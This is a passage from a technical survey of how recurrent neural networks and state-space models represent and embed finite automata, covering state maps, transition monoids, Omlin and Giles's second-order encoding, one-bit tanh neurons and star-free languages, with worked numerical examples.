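- *It is continuous.* For every two different automaton states, some string produces different outputs from them. A finite automaton has finitely many pairs of states, so finitely many test strings tell all its states apart. Fix one vector for each letter in these strings. The network's final output letter on a test string depends continuously on the hidden state from which it starts, because it comes from composing continuous functions. As with a grounding, continuity keeps the letter the same within some positive distance of h. Take the smallest of these distances over all the test strings. Any reachable hidden state closer to h than this passes every test with the same result as h, so ψ sends both to the same automaton state.

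The halving unit does not contradict the proposition, because it does not satisfy the assumption about the readout. It produces the same outputs as the flip-flop, but its output letter jumps from 1 to 0 as the hidden state shrinks to 0.

It also matters that the automaton is finite. Knorozova and Ronca state the proposition for systems that may have infinitely many states, and their proof chooses a test string after choosing the nearby hidden state. With a finite automaton, this order makes no difference, because there are only finitely many test strings to choose from. With infinitely many states, the test strings can become longer and longer as the hidden states get closer, so no single positive distance works for all of them. For example, the halving unit could have a fourth command, *double*, that changes h to min(2h, 1), and could output 1 only if h is exactly 1. This readout is continuous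 on the set 0, 1, ½, ¼, …. The states 0 and 1/2ⁿ are not equivalent, but it takes n doublings to tell them apart. If the corresponding automaton has infinitely many separate states, the map onto them is discontinuous at 0.

Parts of the result are older. Tiňo and colleagues had shown that if a network exactly mimics a minimal finite automaton, merging the network's equivalent hidden states gives back that automaton, up to the names of the states. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved a related theorem for networks with noise. Knorozova and Ronca's version adds continuity, which lets them prove that no network of a certain kind can implement a function by showing that no continuous state map onto the function's minimal automaton can exist.

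### When a structural claim says more

If a network with a continuous output letter agrees exactly with a minimal automaton on all strings, then there is a map from the network's hidden states to the automaton's states. For example, if such a network computes parity at every length, it has states for "even" and "odd". Once we match the initial states, the transition equation determines the map on every reachable hidden state. In three situations, a claim about the network's structure can still be more informative than a claim about its behaviour.

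The evidence covers only a finite sample. The proposition doesn't apply to the capped unit, because the unit's outputs differ from the parity automaton's on some strings. The unit doesn't represent parity in any other way either. If it never leaves a set of states X′, then enough ones take it from any state in X′ to 10, and further ones keep it there. ψ would then have to assign 10 alternately to "even" and "odd", which no function of the state can do.

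Inspecting hidden states may not reveal this fault. If we run the unit on all strings of up to ten bits, we see the hidden states 0 to 10, and labelling them by parity matches every transition that occurs. The fault appears only when we test the update from state 10 with an input of 1. A check of the region condition would include that transition, because it covers every hidden state in a region with every letter, not just the combinations that the sample strings produced. Evidence about structure can therefore support a conclusion about untested lengths if it covers whole regions, but a list of matching transitions from the sample does not.

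The automaton may also not be minimal. For example, a network's hidden state could be a point (a, b) in the plane that starts at (1, 0). An input of 1 rotates the point a quarter turn about the origin, from (a, b) to (−b, a), and an input of 0 leaves it in place. The network outputs a² − b², which is 1 after an even number of ones and −1 after an odd number.

| Reachable hidden state | Four-state counter | Parity automaton | Output |
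|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | even | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | odd | −1 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | even | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 3 | odd | −1 |

Each column of automaton states gives a continuous state map that satisfies the transition equation, so the network represents both machines. The two descriptions are compatible because merging state 0 with 2 and state 1 with 3 turns the finer map into the coarser one. The unit that changes sign gives the same outputs as the rotating point on every string, but it represents only the parity automaton. To find out whether a parity network also counts modulo four, we have to examine its hidden states or give it a new readout. Such a readout can recover the count modulo four from the rotating point, but not from the unit that changes sign.

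In the remaining case, we want the state map to have an additional property, such as simplicity or a margin. The proposition guarantees neither. If a network stores its whole input, the state map can do all the counting, so it need not be simple. The unit hₜ = ½(1 − 2uₜ)hₜ₋₁ shows that a margin can also be missing. It starts at 1, halves its state at every step, and flips the sign when the input is 1. Its state is positive after an even number of ones and negative after an odd number, so in exact arithmetic it implements parity at every length. The state map is the sign, which is continuous on the nonzero numbers. But after twenty steps the states for "even" and "odd" are less than two millionths apart, and this distance halves with every further step, so the margin over all lengths is zero.

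Even a large margin between reachable states does not guarantee that nearby states behave the same way. The unit hₜ = (1 − 2uₜ)hₜ₋₁³ starts at 1 and visits only 1 and −1, which are a distance of 2 apart. If outputs of at least ½ stand for "even" and outputs of at most −½ for "odd", the unit implements parity perfectly when it starts at 1. But when it starts at 0.99, four zero inputs take it to 0.970, 0.914, 0.762 and then 0.443, which stands for neither. The hidden states equivalent to "even" are the numbers from 1 upwards, so they include none just below 1.

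Tiňo and colleagues describe the general reason. For any one string, the hidden states that give the right outputs form an open set, so a small enough change to any of them leaves the outputs right. The states that are right for every string form the intersection of infinitely many open sets, which need not be open. This is compatible with the continuity of ψ, which concerns only reachable hidden states. Every reachable state matches some automaton state, so finitely many test strings can identify which one. An unreachable state close to a reachable one may match no automaton state and fail only on a string much longer than the test strings.

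### Division of transition monoids

A coarser way to compare machines is by the changes that inputs can cause, without regard to individual states. Each input string defines a function that maps each state to the state the machine reaches after reading the string. These functions form the machine's *transition monoid*. A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an element that has no effect. Here the operation is applying one function after another, and the element with no effect is the empty string's function. The parity automaton's monoid has two elements, "stay" and "swap". The flip-flop's has three, "go to high", "go to low" and "stay".

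A language also has a *syntactic monoid*, whose elements are classes of strings and whose operation is concatenation. Two strings v and w are in the same class if, for all strings x and y, xvy and xwy are either both in the language or both outside it. The groups that gave the minimal automaton depend only on what follows a string, while these classes also depend on what comes before it. The monoid is finite exactly when the language is regular. For PARITY, the classes are the strings with an even number of ones and those with an odd number, and they combine like the operations "stay" and "swap" on two states.

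Nowak and colleagues relate the two kinds of monoid through *division*. A monoid M divides a monoid T if we can select elements of T that form a monoid under the same operation, with the same neutral element, and map them onto M by a map that preserves the operation. The selection leaves out changes we do not need, and the map merges changes that are the same in M. If a machine recognises a language, the language's syntactic monoid divides the machine's transition monoid.

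The reason is similar to the one for the state map. If two encoded strings v and w cause the same state change, then for any strings x and y, xvy and xwy lead to the same state. The machine therefore accepts both or neither, so v and w are in the same syntactic class. This lets us map each state change that an encoded string can cause to the class of any string that causes it. The map reaches every class and preserves the operation. For the rotating network, it sends turns of 0° and 180° to the class "even", and turns of 90° and 270° to the class "odd".

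Division can rule out a machine without considering its readout. In the flip-flop's monoid, doing any change twice has the same effect as doing it once. If PARITY's monoid divided the flip-flop's, the operation-preserving map would give "swap" the same property, but two swaps have the same effect as "stay". So PARITY's monoid does not divide the flip-flop's, and no choice of output letters for a flip-flop's two states can make it recognise PARITY. The capped unit fails for a similar reason. On the hidden states from 0 to 10, its possible changes are "add k, but stop at 10". If one with k of at least 1 corresponded to "swap", then doing it ten times would correspond to "stay" and doing it eleven times to "swap". But both send every state to 10, so they are the same change and cannot correspond to two different ones.

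Division is only a necessary condition. A machine that swaps its two states on every 0 and ignores every 1 has the same transition monoid as the parity automaton. But it cannot recognise PARITY unless we exchange the two letters, because it is in the same state after the string 1 as after the empty string, and only the first has an odd number of ones. Division also does not imply agreement on a sample, since the acceptors for even and odd numbers of ones have identical transition monoids and disagree on every string. Nowak and colleagues therefore split the question of whether an architecture can recognise a language into two parts. The algebraic part is to check whether the syntactic monoid divides a monoid that the architecture can produce, and the constructive part is to find suitable components, connections between them and a set of accepting states.

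## Building a network that follows a given automaton

We can use division to show that an architecture cannot recognise a language, but to show that it can, we have to write down the weights of a network that does. *Embedding* an automaton in a network means choosing the weights so that the network follows the automaton. This needs no training, because the transition table determines the weights.

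### One unit for each pair of state and letter

Forcada describes the construction from Minsky's 1967 book. It uses threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The network has one unit for each pair of a state q and a letter σ, and this unit outputs 1 when the automaton is in q and reads σ.

The automaton is in state q exactly when the previous pair of state and letter led to q. The unit for (q, σ) therefore has a connection of weight 1 from every unit whose pair leads to q, and another from the input for σ. One unit was active at the previous step and one letter arrives now, so the weighted sum is 0, 1 or 2, and only 2 reaches the unit's threshold of 3/2.

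For parity this gives four units. All weights not in the table are zero.

| Unit | Fires when | Weight 1 from units | Weight 1 from letter | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | the state is even and 0 arrives | E0, O1 | 0 | 3/2 |
| E1 | the state is even and 1 arrives | E0, O1 | 1 | 3/2 |
| O0 | the state is odd and 0 arrives | E1, O0 | 0 | 3/2 |
| O1 | the state is odd and 1 arrives | E1, O0 | 1 | 3/2 |

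We start with E0 on and the others off, which stands for "even", and feed in 1101.

| Letter | E0 + O1 before | E1 + O0 before | Unit that fires | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | E1 | odd |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | O1 | even |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | E0 | even |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | E1 | odd |

The string has three ones, so "odd" is correct. The readout is the sum E1 + O0, which is 1 in the odd state and 0 in the even state.

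The course notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* start with a network that has one unit per state and arrive at the same design. Each step of that network needs two layers. The first detects the current pair of state and letter, and the second adds up the pairs that lead to each state. Since the second layer only adds, we can merge it into the weights of the next time step. The hidden state then records the latest pair instead of the automaton's current state.

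### Why one unit per state is not enough

A single unit that is on when the count is odd would make the network smaller. But Goudreau and colleagues showed in 1994 that a single-layer *first-order* network, in which each unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights, cannot represent some automata in this way, including parity.

Suppose some unit is on exactly when the number of ones so far is odd. Changing the next letter from 0 to 1 changes the unit's weighted sum by a fixed amount d, whatever the hidden state. This change has to turn the unit on in the even state, which requires a positive d, and off in the odd state, which requires a negative d, so no such unit can exist. Extra hidden units don't help, because they affect the sum equally for both letters. The same argument applies to sigmoid units that count as "on" above some cut-off.

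Goudreau and colleagues found two ways around this limitation. One is to add an output layer and let several units stand for the same state, which they call *state-splitting*. Minsky's network splits "odd" between E1 and O0. Not every state needs splitting, and for parity two units are enough. Let s be the previous value of E1 + O0 and u the incoming bit. E1 fires if u − s is at least ½, O0 fires if s − u is at least ½, and the state is even when both are off. The other solution is to multiply the state by the input, which makes the network *second-order*.

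### What a sigmoid does to small errors

Threshold units output exactly 0 or 1, so each step starts from a clean state. A sigmoid unit outputs something in between, and the network feeds this error back in at the next step. Let sig(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and replace the threshold in Minsky's network by a sigmoid with gain g, so that for example

E0ₜ = sig(g(E0ₜ₋₁ + O1ₜ₋₁ + u₀ − 3/2)),

where u₀ is 1 if the letter is 0. With g = 4 and a string of zeros, the sum E1 + O0 should stay at 0. Instead it is 0.24 after one letter, then 0.34, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.52. If a sum above ½ means "odd", the network gets every string of up to four zeros right and 00000 wrong.

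With g = 10 the same sum settles at about 0.014, and the network is correct on inputs of every length. To see this, suppose the sum for the true state lies between 0.99 and 1.01 and the other sum between 0 and 0.02. After a 0, both sums stay in these intervals, and after a 1 they swap intervals, as they should. The network starts with sums of 1 and 0, so it meets the region condition. Whether the errors grow therefore depends on the gain, so we need to know how large the gain must be for an arbitrary automaton.

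### Omlin and Giles's encoding

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, answer this for second-order networks. They wanted to avoid the instability that trained networks show on long strings. Their network has one neuron Sᵢ for each of the automaton's n states, plus a response neuron S₀ that signals acceptance. Letters arrive as one-hot vectors I with m coordinates, and the update is

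Sᵢ(t+1) = sig(bᵢ + Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ(t) Iₖ(t)).

The product Sⱼ Iₖ is large only if the automaton is in state j and letter k arrives, so it does the job of Minsky's pair units. A single number H, the *rule strength*, fixes all the weights:

- If letter k takes state j to state i, then Wᵢⱼₖ = H.
- If letter k takes state j to some other state, then Wⱼⱼₖ = −H, which switches the old neuron off.
- W₀ⱼₖ is H if the transition leads to an accepting state and −H if it does not.
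- All other weights are 0, and every bias is −H/2.

The network starts with the neuron for the initial state at 1 and the other state neurons at 0. The response neuron, S₀, starts at 1 if the initial state is accepting and at 0 otherwise. The network accepts a string if S₀ is above ½ after the last symbol.

For parity, write E and O for the two state neurons. On a 0 the update is

E′ = sig(H(E − ½)),  O′ = sig(H(O − ½)),

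and on a 1 it is

E′ = sig(H(O − E − ½)),  O′ = sig(H(E − O − ½)).

With H = 8, the string 1101 produces the following values.

| Neuron | start | after 1 | after 1 | after 0 | after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0.000 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.000 |
| O | 0 | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.976 |

### Why the signals stay apart

At each step one state neuron should be high and the rest low. The low signals are the danger, because each of them is slightly above zero and many of them may feed the same neuron. Omlin and Giles consider the worst case, in which a neuron that should stay low receives n low signals, all with weight +H. If f₀ = 0 and

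fₜ₊₁ = sig(H(n fₜ − ½)),

then no low signal at time t exceeds fₜ. This follows by induction, because sig is an increasing function.

The sequence fₜ rises toward a fixed point, a value that the update leaves unchanged. If H is large enough, there are three fixed points. The lowest and highest attract nearby values, and the middle one repels them. Starting from 0, the sequence converges to the lowest, φ, so no low signal ever exceeds φ, however long the string. If H is too small, only a high fixed point remains, and the bound fₜ rises toward it.

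The change happens where two of the fixed points merge. Omlin and Giles cannot solve the fixed-point equation for x, but they can solve it for n or H, and they find the critical values

n = 1 / (2x(1 + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/x))),  H = 2(1 + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/x)) / (1 − x).

For a given n, the first equation gives x, and the second uses x to give the smallest safe H. This H is 4 for n = 1, about 11.5 for n = 10, 16.9 for n = 100 and 22.0 for n = 1,000. From n = 10 on, multiplying the number of states by ten adds only about 5 to H.

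A neuron that should become high receives H times the old high signal. In the worst case it also loses H times its own low signal, because its weight to itself is −H. High signals therefore never fall below the sequence with g₀ = 1 and

gₜ₊₁ = sig(H(gₜ − fₜ − ½)).

This recurrence is awkward to analyse because it contains both g and f. Omlin and Giles replace fₜ with its upper limit φ, which can only make the bound worse, and then look for the fixed points of an equation in g alone. This gives a second lower limit on H, and H has to exceed both limits.

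In the parity network with H = 8, low signals stay at or below 0.022 and high signals at or above 0.973. Substituting these two intervals into the four update equations confirms this. The intervals are regions in Forcada's sense and are at least 0.95 apart, so the network has a margin as well as the right outputs.

### The test, and a gap in the sharper theorem

Omlin and Giles tested the encoding on a randomly generated minimal automaton with 100 states and two letters. They built a network of 101 recurrent neurons for each value of H from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1, and ran each network on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000. The error rate fell steeply between H = 5 and H = 6, and there were no errors above 6.3. On its own, this test shows only that the network and the automaton agree on a sample of strings. The worst-case formula gives H = 16.9, which is much higher than the network needed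 on these strings.

Most neurons receive far fewer than n low signals. Omlin and Giles therefore replace n with D, the largest number of states that any one letter sends to the same state. For parity, D is 1 because each letter sends the two states to different states. They report that an H of about 6 is enough for random automata of any size, but that H must grow with the automaton's size if many states share a successor.

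The sharper version works for the state neurons but not always for the response neuron, which receives a signal from all n states, whatever D is. Take a counter that counts ones modulo 50 and accepts only when the count is 0. Here D = 1, and H = 8 satisfies the stated conditions. After a single 0, the neuron for count 0 is at 0.982 and the other 49 are at 0.018 each, or 0.88 in total. These 49 signals enter the response neuron with weight −H and nearly cancel the correct one. The bias then outweighs what remains, so the network rejects the string 00, which contains no ones and should be accepted. The proof combines the inequalities for accepting and rejecting into one, which eliminates the bias. Raising H to 10 fixes this counter, and the original condition, with n in place of D, also prevents the error. A different readout would work too, because the state neurons are correct.

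Omlin and Giles also let the unprogrammed weights take random values between −W and W, as they would at the start of training. The network still follows the automaton if W is small enough. The largest permitted W grows with H and shrinks as the network gets larger.

### A first-order alternative

Paolo Frasconi and colleagues had already embedded automata in first-order sigmoid networks in 1993, using a method that Omlin and Giles summarise. Each state neuron also represents one state, but three feedforward layers between the state neurons compute logical ANDs and ORs. The weights come from solving a set of linear constraints.

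The method requires that only one state neuron switch at a time, but moving from one one-hot code to another switches two. Frasconi and colleagues therefore first change the automaton by inserting a temporary state in which both neurons are on. This state is ambiguous if the same letter leads from each of two states to the other, as the letter 1 does in the parity automaton, because the network could be moving to either one. The construction then needs further states to distinguish the two cases.

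For n states and m letters, the network has at most 2mn − m + 3n neurons and m(n² + m + 5n − 5) + 6n weights. For parity these limits are 12 neurons and 34 weights, compared with 3 neurons and 10 nonzero weights (not counting biases) in Omlin and Giles's encoding. The more important difference is that a transition usually takes several time steps, and its duration varies with the input. Frasconi and colleagues wanted this for speech recognition, where sounds vary in length. But such a network can satisfy the region condition only if each letter stays on long enough for the transition to finish, and if we compare the network with the automaton when the transition finishes.

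### How many units an automaton needs

Most N-state automata cannot be embedded in a network of about log₂ N on-off units, even though k such units have 2ᵏ possible hidden states. Noga Alon, A. K. Dewdney and Teunis Ott proved the first bounds in 1991, and Bill Horne and Don Hush proved bounds for a different kind of network in 1996. Forcada summarises both sets of bounds for threshold units and machines with binary inputs and outputs. The table gives the number of units that the hardest N-state machines need, up to constant factors.

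| Network | Restriction | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| one layer per time step (Alon and colleagues) | none | at least (N log N)^(1/3), at most N^(3/4) |
| several layers per time step (Horne and Hush) | none | N^(1/2) |
| several layers per time step (Horne and Hush) | weights and thresholds are 1 or −1 | (N log N)^(1/2) |
| either kind | few inputs per unit | N |

The lower bound in the first row comes from counting. There are N²ᴺ transition tables for N states and two letters. About Nᴺ remain if we count tables that differ only in state names as one, so specifying one takes about N log N bits. A threshold unit with k on-off inputs can compute at most 2^(k²) different functions, so k units give at most 2^(k³) networks. There can be a network for every automaton only if k³ is at least about N log N.

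The same counting argument shows why restricting the weights or connections means more units are needed. If every weight is 1 or −1, the k² weights encode k² bits, so k² must reach N log N. If each unit has at most c inputs, its connections encode about c log k bits, so k log k must reach N log N up to a constant, and k must grow in proportion to N. Minsky's network and the one-hot encodings are therefore wasteful only if units may have many inputs and freely chosen weights. These bounds apply to the worst case, and some automata need far fewer units. For example, a counter modulo a large power of two can keep its count in binary.

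For sigmoid units, Omlin and Giles's n + 1 neurons are an upper bound, and they left open whether fewer would do.

Recurrent language models have to assign each string a probability, not just accept or reject it. Svete, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*, compare them with probabilistic automata, whose transitions carry probabilities. If several transitions on the same letter leave one state, the letters no longer determine the current state, and some of these automata have no deterministic equivalent. The network then has to keep a weight for every state the automaton might be in. Svete and colleagues prove that simple recurrent networks with the activation function max(0, x) can reproduce the probabilities of any such automaton exactly, given a suitable output function, and can approximate them arbitrarily closely with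 the usual softmax output. Their proof lets the number of bits per hidden unit grow in proportion to the length of the string, which isn't necessary for a deterministic automaton because one fixed code per state is enough.

A fixed-precision recurrent model with b bits of hidden state has at most 2ᵇ configurations, so without outside memory it can recognise only regular languages. A particular kind of update may not be able to use all of those configurations.

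### Zero-one matrices in linear recurrent models

Many recent sequence models, including *state-space models*, have no sigmoid in the recurrence. In the versions relevant here, the current input selects a matrix and a vector, and the update is hₜ = A(uₜ)hₜ₋₁ + b(uₜ). Since the steps are linear, a computer can combine the matrices for a long sequence in parallel.

Embedding an automaton in such a model takes very little work. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, represent state i by the one-hot vector eᵢ and set b to zero. In the matrix for a letter, column i is the one-hot vector of the state that i moves to. Multiplying the matrix by eᵢ picks out column i, so one step of the network is one step of the automaton. With semicolons between rows, and with "even" and "high" as the first state, the matrices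 for the two running examples are:

| Automaton | Letter | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| parity | 0 | [1 0; 0 1] |
| parity | 1 | [0 1; 1 0] |
| flip-flop | *set* | [1 1; 0 0] |
| flip-flop | *reset* | [0 0; 1 1] |
| flip-flop | *read* | [1 0; 0 1] |

Every number is 0 or 1, so the arithmetic is exact even at very low precision, and there is no H to choose. Multiplying the matrices for a string gives the state change that the whole string causes, so the products form a copy of the transition monoid. Zubić and colleagues present this construction as a classical building block. It does not correct errors. The parity matrices only copy or swap coordinates, so a random error in the hidden state never shrinks, whereas a sigmoid with a large H pulls the state back towards the fixed point.

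One dimension per state is almost the minimum. Zubić and colleagues prove that the hardest automata with B states and two letters need exactly B − 1 dimensions if each letter has to act in a single update. A network needs only B − 1 if it represents the last state by the zero vector and b supplies that state's successor. Parity then fits in one number h, which an input of 1 changes to 1 − h.

The lower bound uses an automaton with states 0 to B − 1 and two letters. The first letter moves each state up by one but leaves the last where it is. If the coordinates are shifted so that the last state is the zero vector, this letter acts as a matrix A. Repeatedly applying A carries the vector y₀ of state 0 through the vectors of all the other states and finally to zero. If the B − 1 nonzero vectors were linearly dependent, we could apply A just often enough to carry the earliest vector in the dependence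 to the last nonzero vector. All later vectors in the dependence would become zero, so a nonzero multiple of a nonzero vector would equal zero, which is impossible. The vectors are therefore independent and need B − 1 dimensions.

The second letter moves each state up by one, except the last, which it moves back to 0. This letter prevents a model with several layers from distinguishing some states in one layer and the rest in another. The only groupings of states that both letters preserve are the one that puts all states together and the one that keeps them all apart. The first layer that distinguishes any two states must therefore distinguish all of them, and that layer needs the B − 1 dimensions by itself. This bound does not apply to threshold units because their updates are not linear.

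The practical obstacle is that combining steps in parallel requires multiplying the matrices, and multiplying two general N-by-N matrices takes on the order of N³ operations. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) restricts each matrix to a product PD, where P has a single 1 in every column, like the matrices above, and D is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers. The product of two such matrices has the same form and takes only about N operations to compute. The paper's model, PD-SSM, can embed any N-state automaton in one layer with N dimensions.

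The trained model can only approach this limit, because Terzić and colleagues keep every number in D strictly below 1 in magnitude so that the hidden state stays bounded. The nonzero coordinate therefore shrinks at every step. If it shrank by a factor of 0.999 per step, it would be 0.77 after 256 letters and 0.00005 after 10,000. Its position is still correct, so a readout that picks the largest coordinate works until the number becomes too small to store.

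Terzić and colleagues' lower bound of N − 1 dimensions assumes that each automaton state has one vector. Without this assumption, a single real number can store the entire input, as in the base-4 unit, and an exponentially large lookup table can map that number to the automaton's state.

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Terzić and colleagues trained models on strings of 3 to 40 letters and tested them on strings of up to 256. On parity, PD-SSM averaged 99.9% over five runs. The same model without P averaged 61.8%, although complex diagonal matrices can also represent parity. PD-SSM also learned to track several automata whose states are the 120 orderings of five objects. But when the alphabet grew to 32 rearrangements, its best accuracy was 1.07%, even though a layer with 128 dimensions has room for all 120 states.

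### Starting training from an automaton

An embedding can also serve as the starting point for training, which is how Omlin and Giles had used theirs since 1992. They programmed the transitions they knew and left the other weights free. They found that the more transitions they programmed, the less time training took.

*Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) does the same for state-space models. It uses an older type whose matrices do not depend on the input, with the update x′ = Ax + Bμ for an input vector μ. If μ encodes only the letter, this type cannot follow the parity automaton with one vector per state, for the same reason the single parity unit failed. Changing the letter from 0 to 1 adds the same vector to the new state, whatever the current state is. That vector would have to change the new state from "even" to "odd" when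 the current state is "even", and from "odd" to "even" when it is "odd", which is possible only if the two states are the same point.

Fishell and colleagues avoid this problem by letting μ be a one-hot code for the pair of current state and letter. A is the identity matrix, and the column of B for state i and letter j is the vector of the next state minus the vector of state i, so adding it replaces the old state with the new one. The embedding is exact, but μ combines the state and letter before the linear update is applied. If μ takes the state from the network's own hidden vector, the network is effectively second-order. If a separate automaton supplies the state, that automaton tracks it instead of the network.

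The experiments used arbiters from the SYNTCOMP benchmark collection, which are controllers that decide which of several clients' competing requests to grant. Each network's initial weights came from an arbiter's automaton, with a little random noise added to the weights that were zero. The network then had to learn a modified task, in which no client may receive more than three grants above the average. This requires a running count with no upper limit, so no finite automaton can do it, and the initial networks got only 10% to 50% right.

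Networks that started from the automaton reached 90% test accuracy 243 epochs (passes through the training data) earlier on average than networks that started from random weights. On one arbiter with five clients, the networks that started from the automaton were close to perfect after 300 epochs, while those that started from random weights had reached only 60% after 950. The one-hot codes make these networks large, because every combination of requests counts as a separate letter and every pair of state and letter needs its own input. With five or six clients, some runs on one type of arbiter used up all 10 gigabytes of the graphics card's memory.

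## One-bit neurons and the automata that chains of them implement

Minsky's network and the encoding by Omlin and Giles give each state, or each pair of state and letter, its own unit. Knorozova and Ronca build automata out of smaller parts, neurons that each store one bit. This also lets them prove that the neurons can follow a flip-flop but not the parity automaton if the recurrent weights are positive and there are no loops between neurons.

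### A neuron that stores one bit

The neuron's state is a single number h, and its update is h′ = tanh(wh + v). The recurrent weight w is fixed, and a feedforward network computes v from the input. Knorozova and Ronca call this a *flip-flop neuron* if we can choose two disjoint closed intervals of states, low and high, and three disjoint closed intervals of values of v, for *set*, *reset* and *read*, that meet four requirements:

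- a *set* value takes every low or high state to a high state
- a *reset* value takes every low or high state to a low state
- a *read* value takes high states to high states
- a *read* value takes low states to low states

The intervals for v must be longer than a single point. The requirements are the region condition for the flip-flop, with an interval of inputs for each command. For w = 2, the following intervals work.

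| Interval | Values |
|---|---|
| low states | −1 to −0.707 |
| high states | 0.707 to 1 |
| *read* | v from −0.533 to 0.533 |
| *set* | v of at least 2.881 |
| *reset* | v of at most −2.881 |

Because tanh is increasing, we only need to check the worst cases. The weakest high state with the most harmful *read* value gives tanh(2 × 0.707 − 0.533) = tanh(0.881) = 0.707. The lowest state with the weakest *set* value gives tanh(−2 + 2.881), which is also 0.707. Both results lie on the edge of the high interval, and all other combinations fall further inside it. The remaining cases follow by symmetry.

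The width of the *read* interval measures how much noise the stored bit can tolerate. If the intended value is 0, an error of up to 0.533 in either direction leaves the bit intact, even if it recurs at every step. A steady −0.6 does not. Starting from 0.707, the state falls to 0.672, 0.631 and 0.580, and it is negative after seven steps. For v between −0.533 and 0.533, the update has a stable fixed point near each end of the range, but below −0.533 the upper one disappears. This is why, for the unit tanh(2h + u), an input of −0.5 could count as *read*, while −1 had no correct grounding.

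The *read* interval is widest when the inner edges of the state intervals are at ±√(1 − 1/w). A larger weight makes the neuron more tolerant, but changing the bit also takes stronger commands.

| Weight w | High states start at | Largest harmless *read* error | Weakest *set* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 1.411 |
| 1.5 | 0.577 | 0.208 | 2.158 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.533 | 2.881 |
| 4 | 0.866 | 2.147 | 5.317 |

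With a weight of 1 or less there is no *read* interval, because for any constant v all states converge to the same value.

The intervals need not be symmetric. With w = 2, we could also count −1 to 0.197 as low and 0.762 to 1 as high. The *read* values would then run from −0.523 to −0.195 and no longer include 0.

### A cascade for (ab)*

In a *cascade*, the neurons form a sequence, and each one receives the external input and the states of the neurons before it, but not the states of those after it. Cascades suit recurrent cascade correlation, a training method Scott Fahlman introduced in 1990 that adds one neuron at a time without having to rewire the earlier ones.

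Two flip-flop neurons are enough for the language (ab)*, which contains the empty string, ab, abab and so on. The first neuron, p, remembers whether the last letter was an a. The second, q, records an error if the same letter occurs twice in a row. Let s be 1 for the letter a and −1 for b. The updates are

p′ = tanh(2p + 3s),  q′ = tanh(2q + 5 max(0, |s + p| − 1)).

If the new letter repeats the last one, s and p have the same sign, so |s + p| is at least 1.707 and q receives at least 3.5, which is a *set* value. Otherwise |s + p| is at most 0.293 and q receives 0, which is a *read* value. Both neurons start at −1, as if the last letter had been a b, so a string that begins with b also counts as an error. The network accepts if both neurons are low. It behaves as follows on the string abba.

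| | start | after a | after b | after b | after a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | −1 | 0.762 | −0.901 | −1.000 | 0.762 |
| q | −1 | −0.964 | −0.959 | 0.989 | 0.962 |
| accepts | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Neuron p never uses q's state, so this is a cascade. It is correct for strings of every length because each neuron always receives a value from one of its three intervals.

### Star-free languages and the Krohn–Rhodes theorem

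A language is *star-free* if we can build it from finite sets of strings by union, concatenation and complement, without the star, the operation that allows unlimited repetition. The language (ab)* is star-free even though we usually write it with a star. Apart from the empty string, it consists of the strings that start with a, end with b and contain neither aa nor bb.

Equivalently, a regular language is star-free if and only if there is a number n such that, for all strings x, y and z, xyⁿz and xyⁿ⁺¹z are either both in the language or both outside it. The language (ab)* meets this condition with n = 2. PARITY fails it for every n, because adding one more 1 always changes whether the string is in the language. Counting up to a fixed limit is star-free, but counting modulo a number is not.

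Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes (1965) proved that every semiautomaton has a homomorphic representation by a cascade of flip-flops and simple groups. A *group* is a monoid in which every element has an inverse, like the "stay" and "swap" of the parity automaton. It is *simple* if, somewhat like a prime number, it does not break down into smaller ones. Each finite group defines a semiautomaton whose states and letters are both the group's elements, and in which reading a letter multiplies the current state by it. If a semiautomaton is *group-free*, meaning that no nontrivial group divides its transition monoid, then flip-flops alone are enough. Group-free automata are exactly those that recognise star-free languages.

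Knorozova and Ronca use the theorem to prove that cascades of flip-flop neurons can implement every star-free regular function. The proof replaces one part at a time:

1. A star-free function has an automaton with a group-free semiautomaton, and Krohn and Rhodes turn it into a cascade of flip-flops.
2. A flip-flop neuron replaces each flip-flop. Its command depends on the letter and on the bits stored earlier in the cascade. The neurons that store these bits have separate, closed state intervals, so the map from their states to bits is itself a symbol grounding, and the command is a continuous function of what the neuron sees.
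3. Feedforward networks approximate the commands and the readout, with errors small enough for the input intervals and the output grounding to absorb.

The neurons can all be tanh neurons with positive weights. The approximation errors do not build up over time, because each neuron returns to its low or high interval at every step.

As a larger example, Knorozova and Ronca design a cascade of flip-flops that detects five alternating peaks and troughs in share prices, with each peak lower than the last and each trough higher. The cascade stores the previous price, the latest peak and the latest trough in binary, along with the direction of the last price change and the number of turning points found so far. For N-bit prices this takes 3N + 9 flip-flops, or 57 for 16-bit prices. An automaton with a separate state for every combination of these 57 bits would have 2⁵⁷ states.

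### Why positive weights cannot track parity

C. Lee Giles and colleagues showed in 1995 that cascades with monotone activation functions cannot recognise some regular languages. Knorozova and Ronca show that cascades of tanh neurons with positive weights can implement all star-free regular functions but no other regular functions, so they cannot implement parity.

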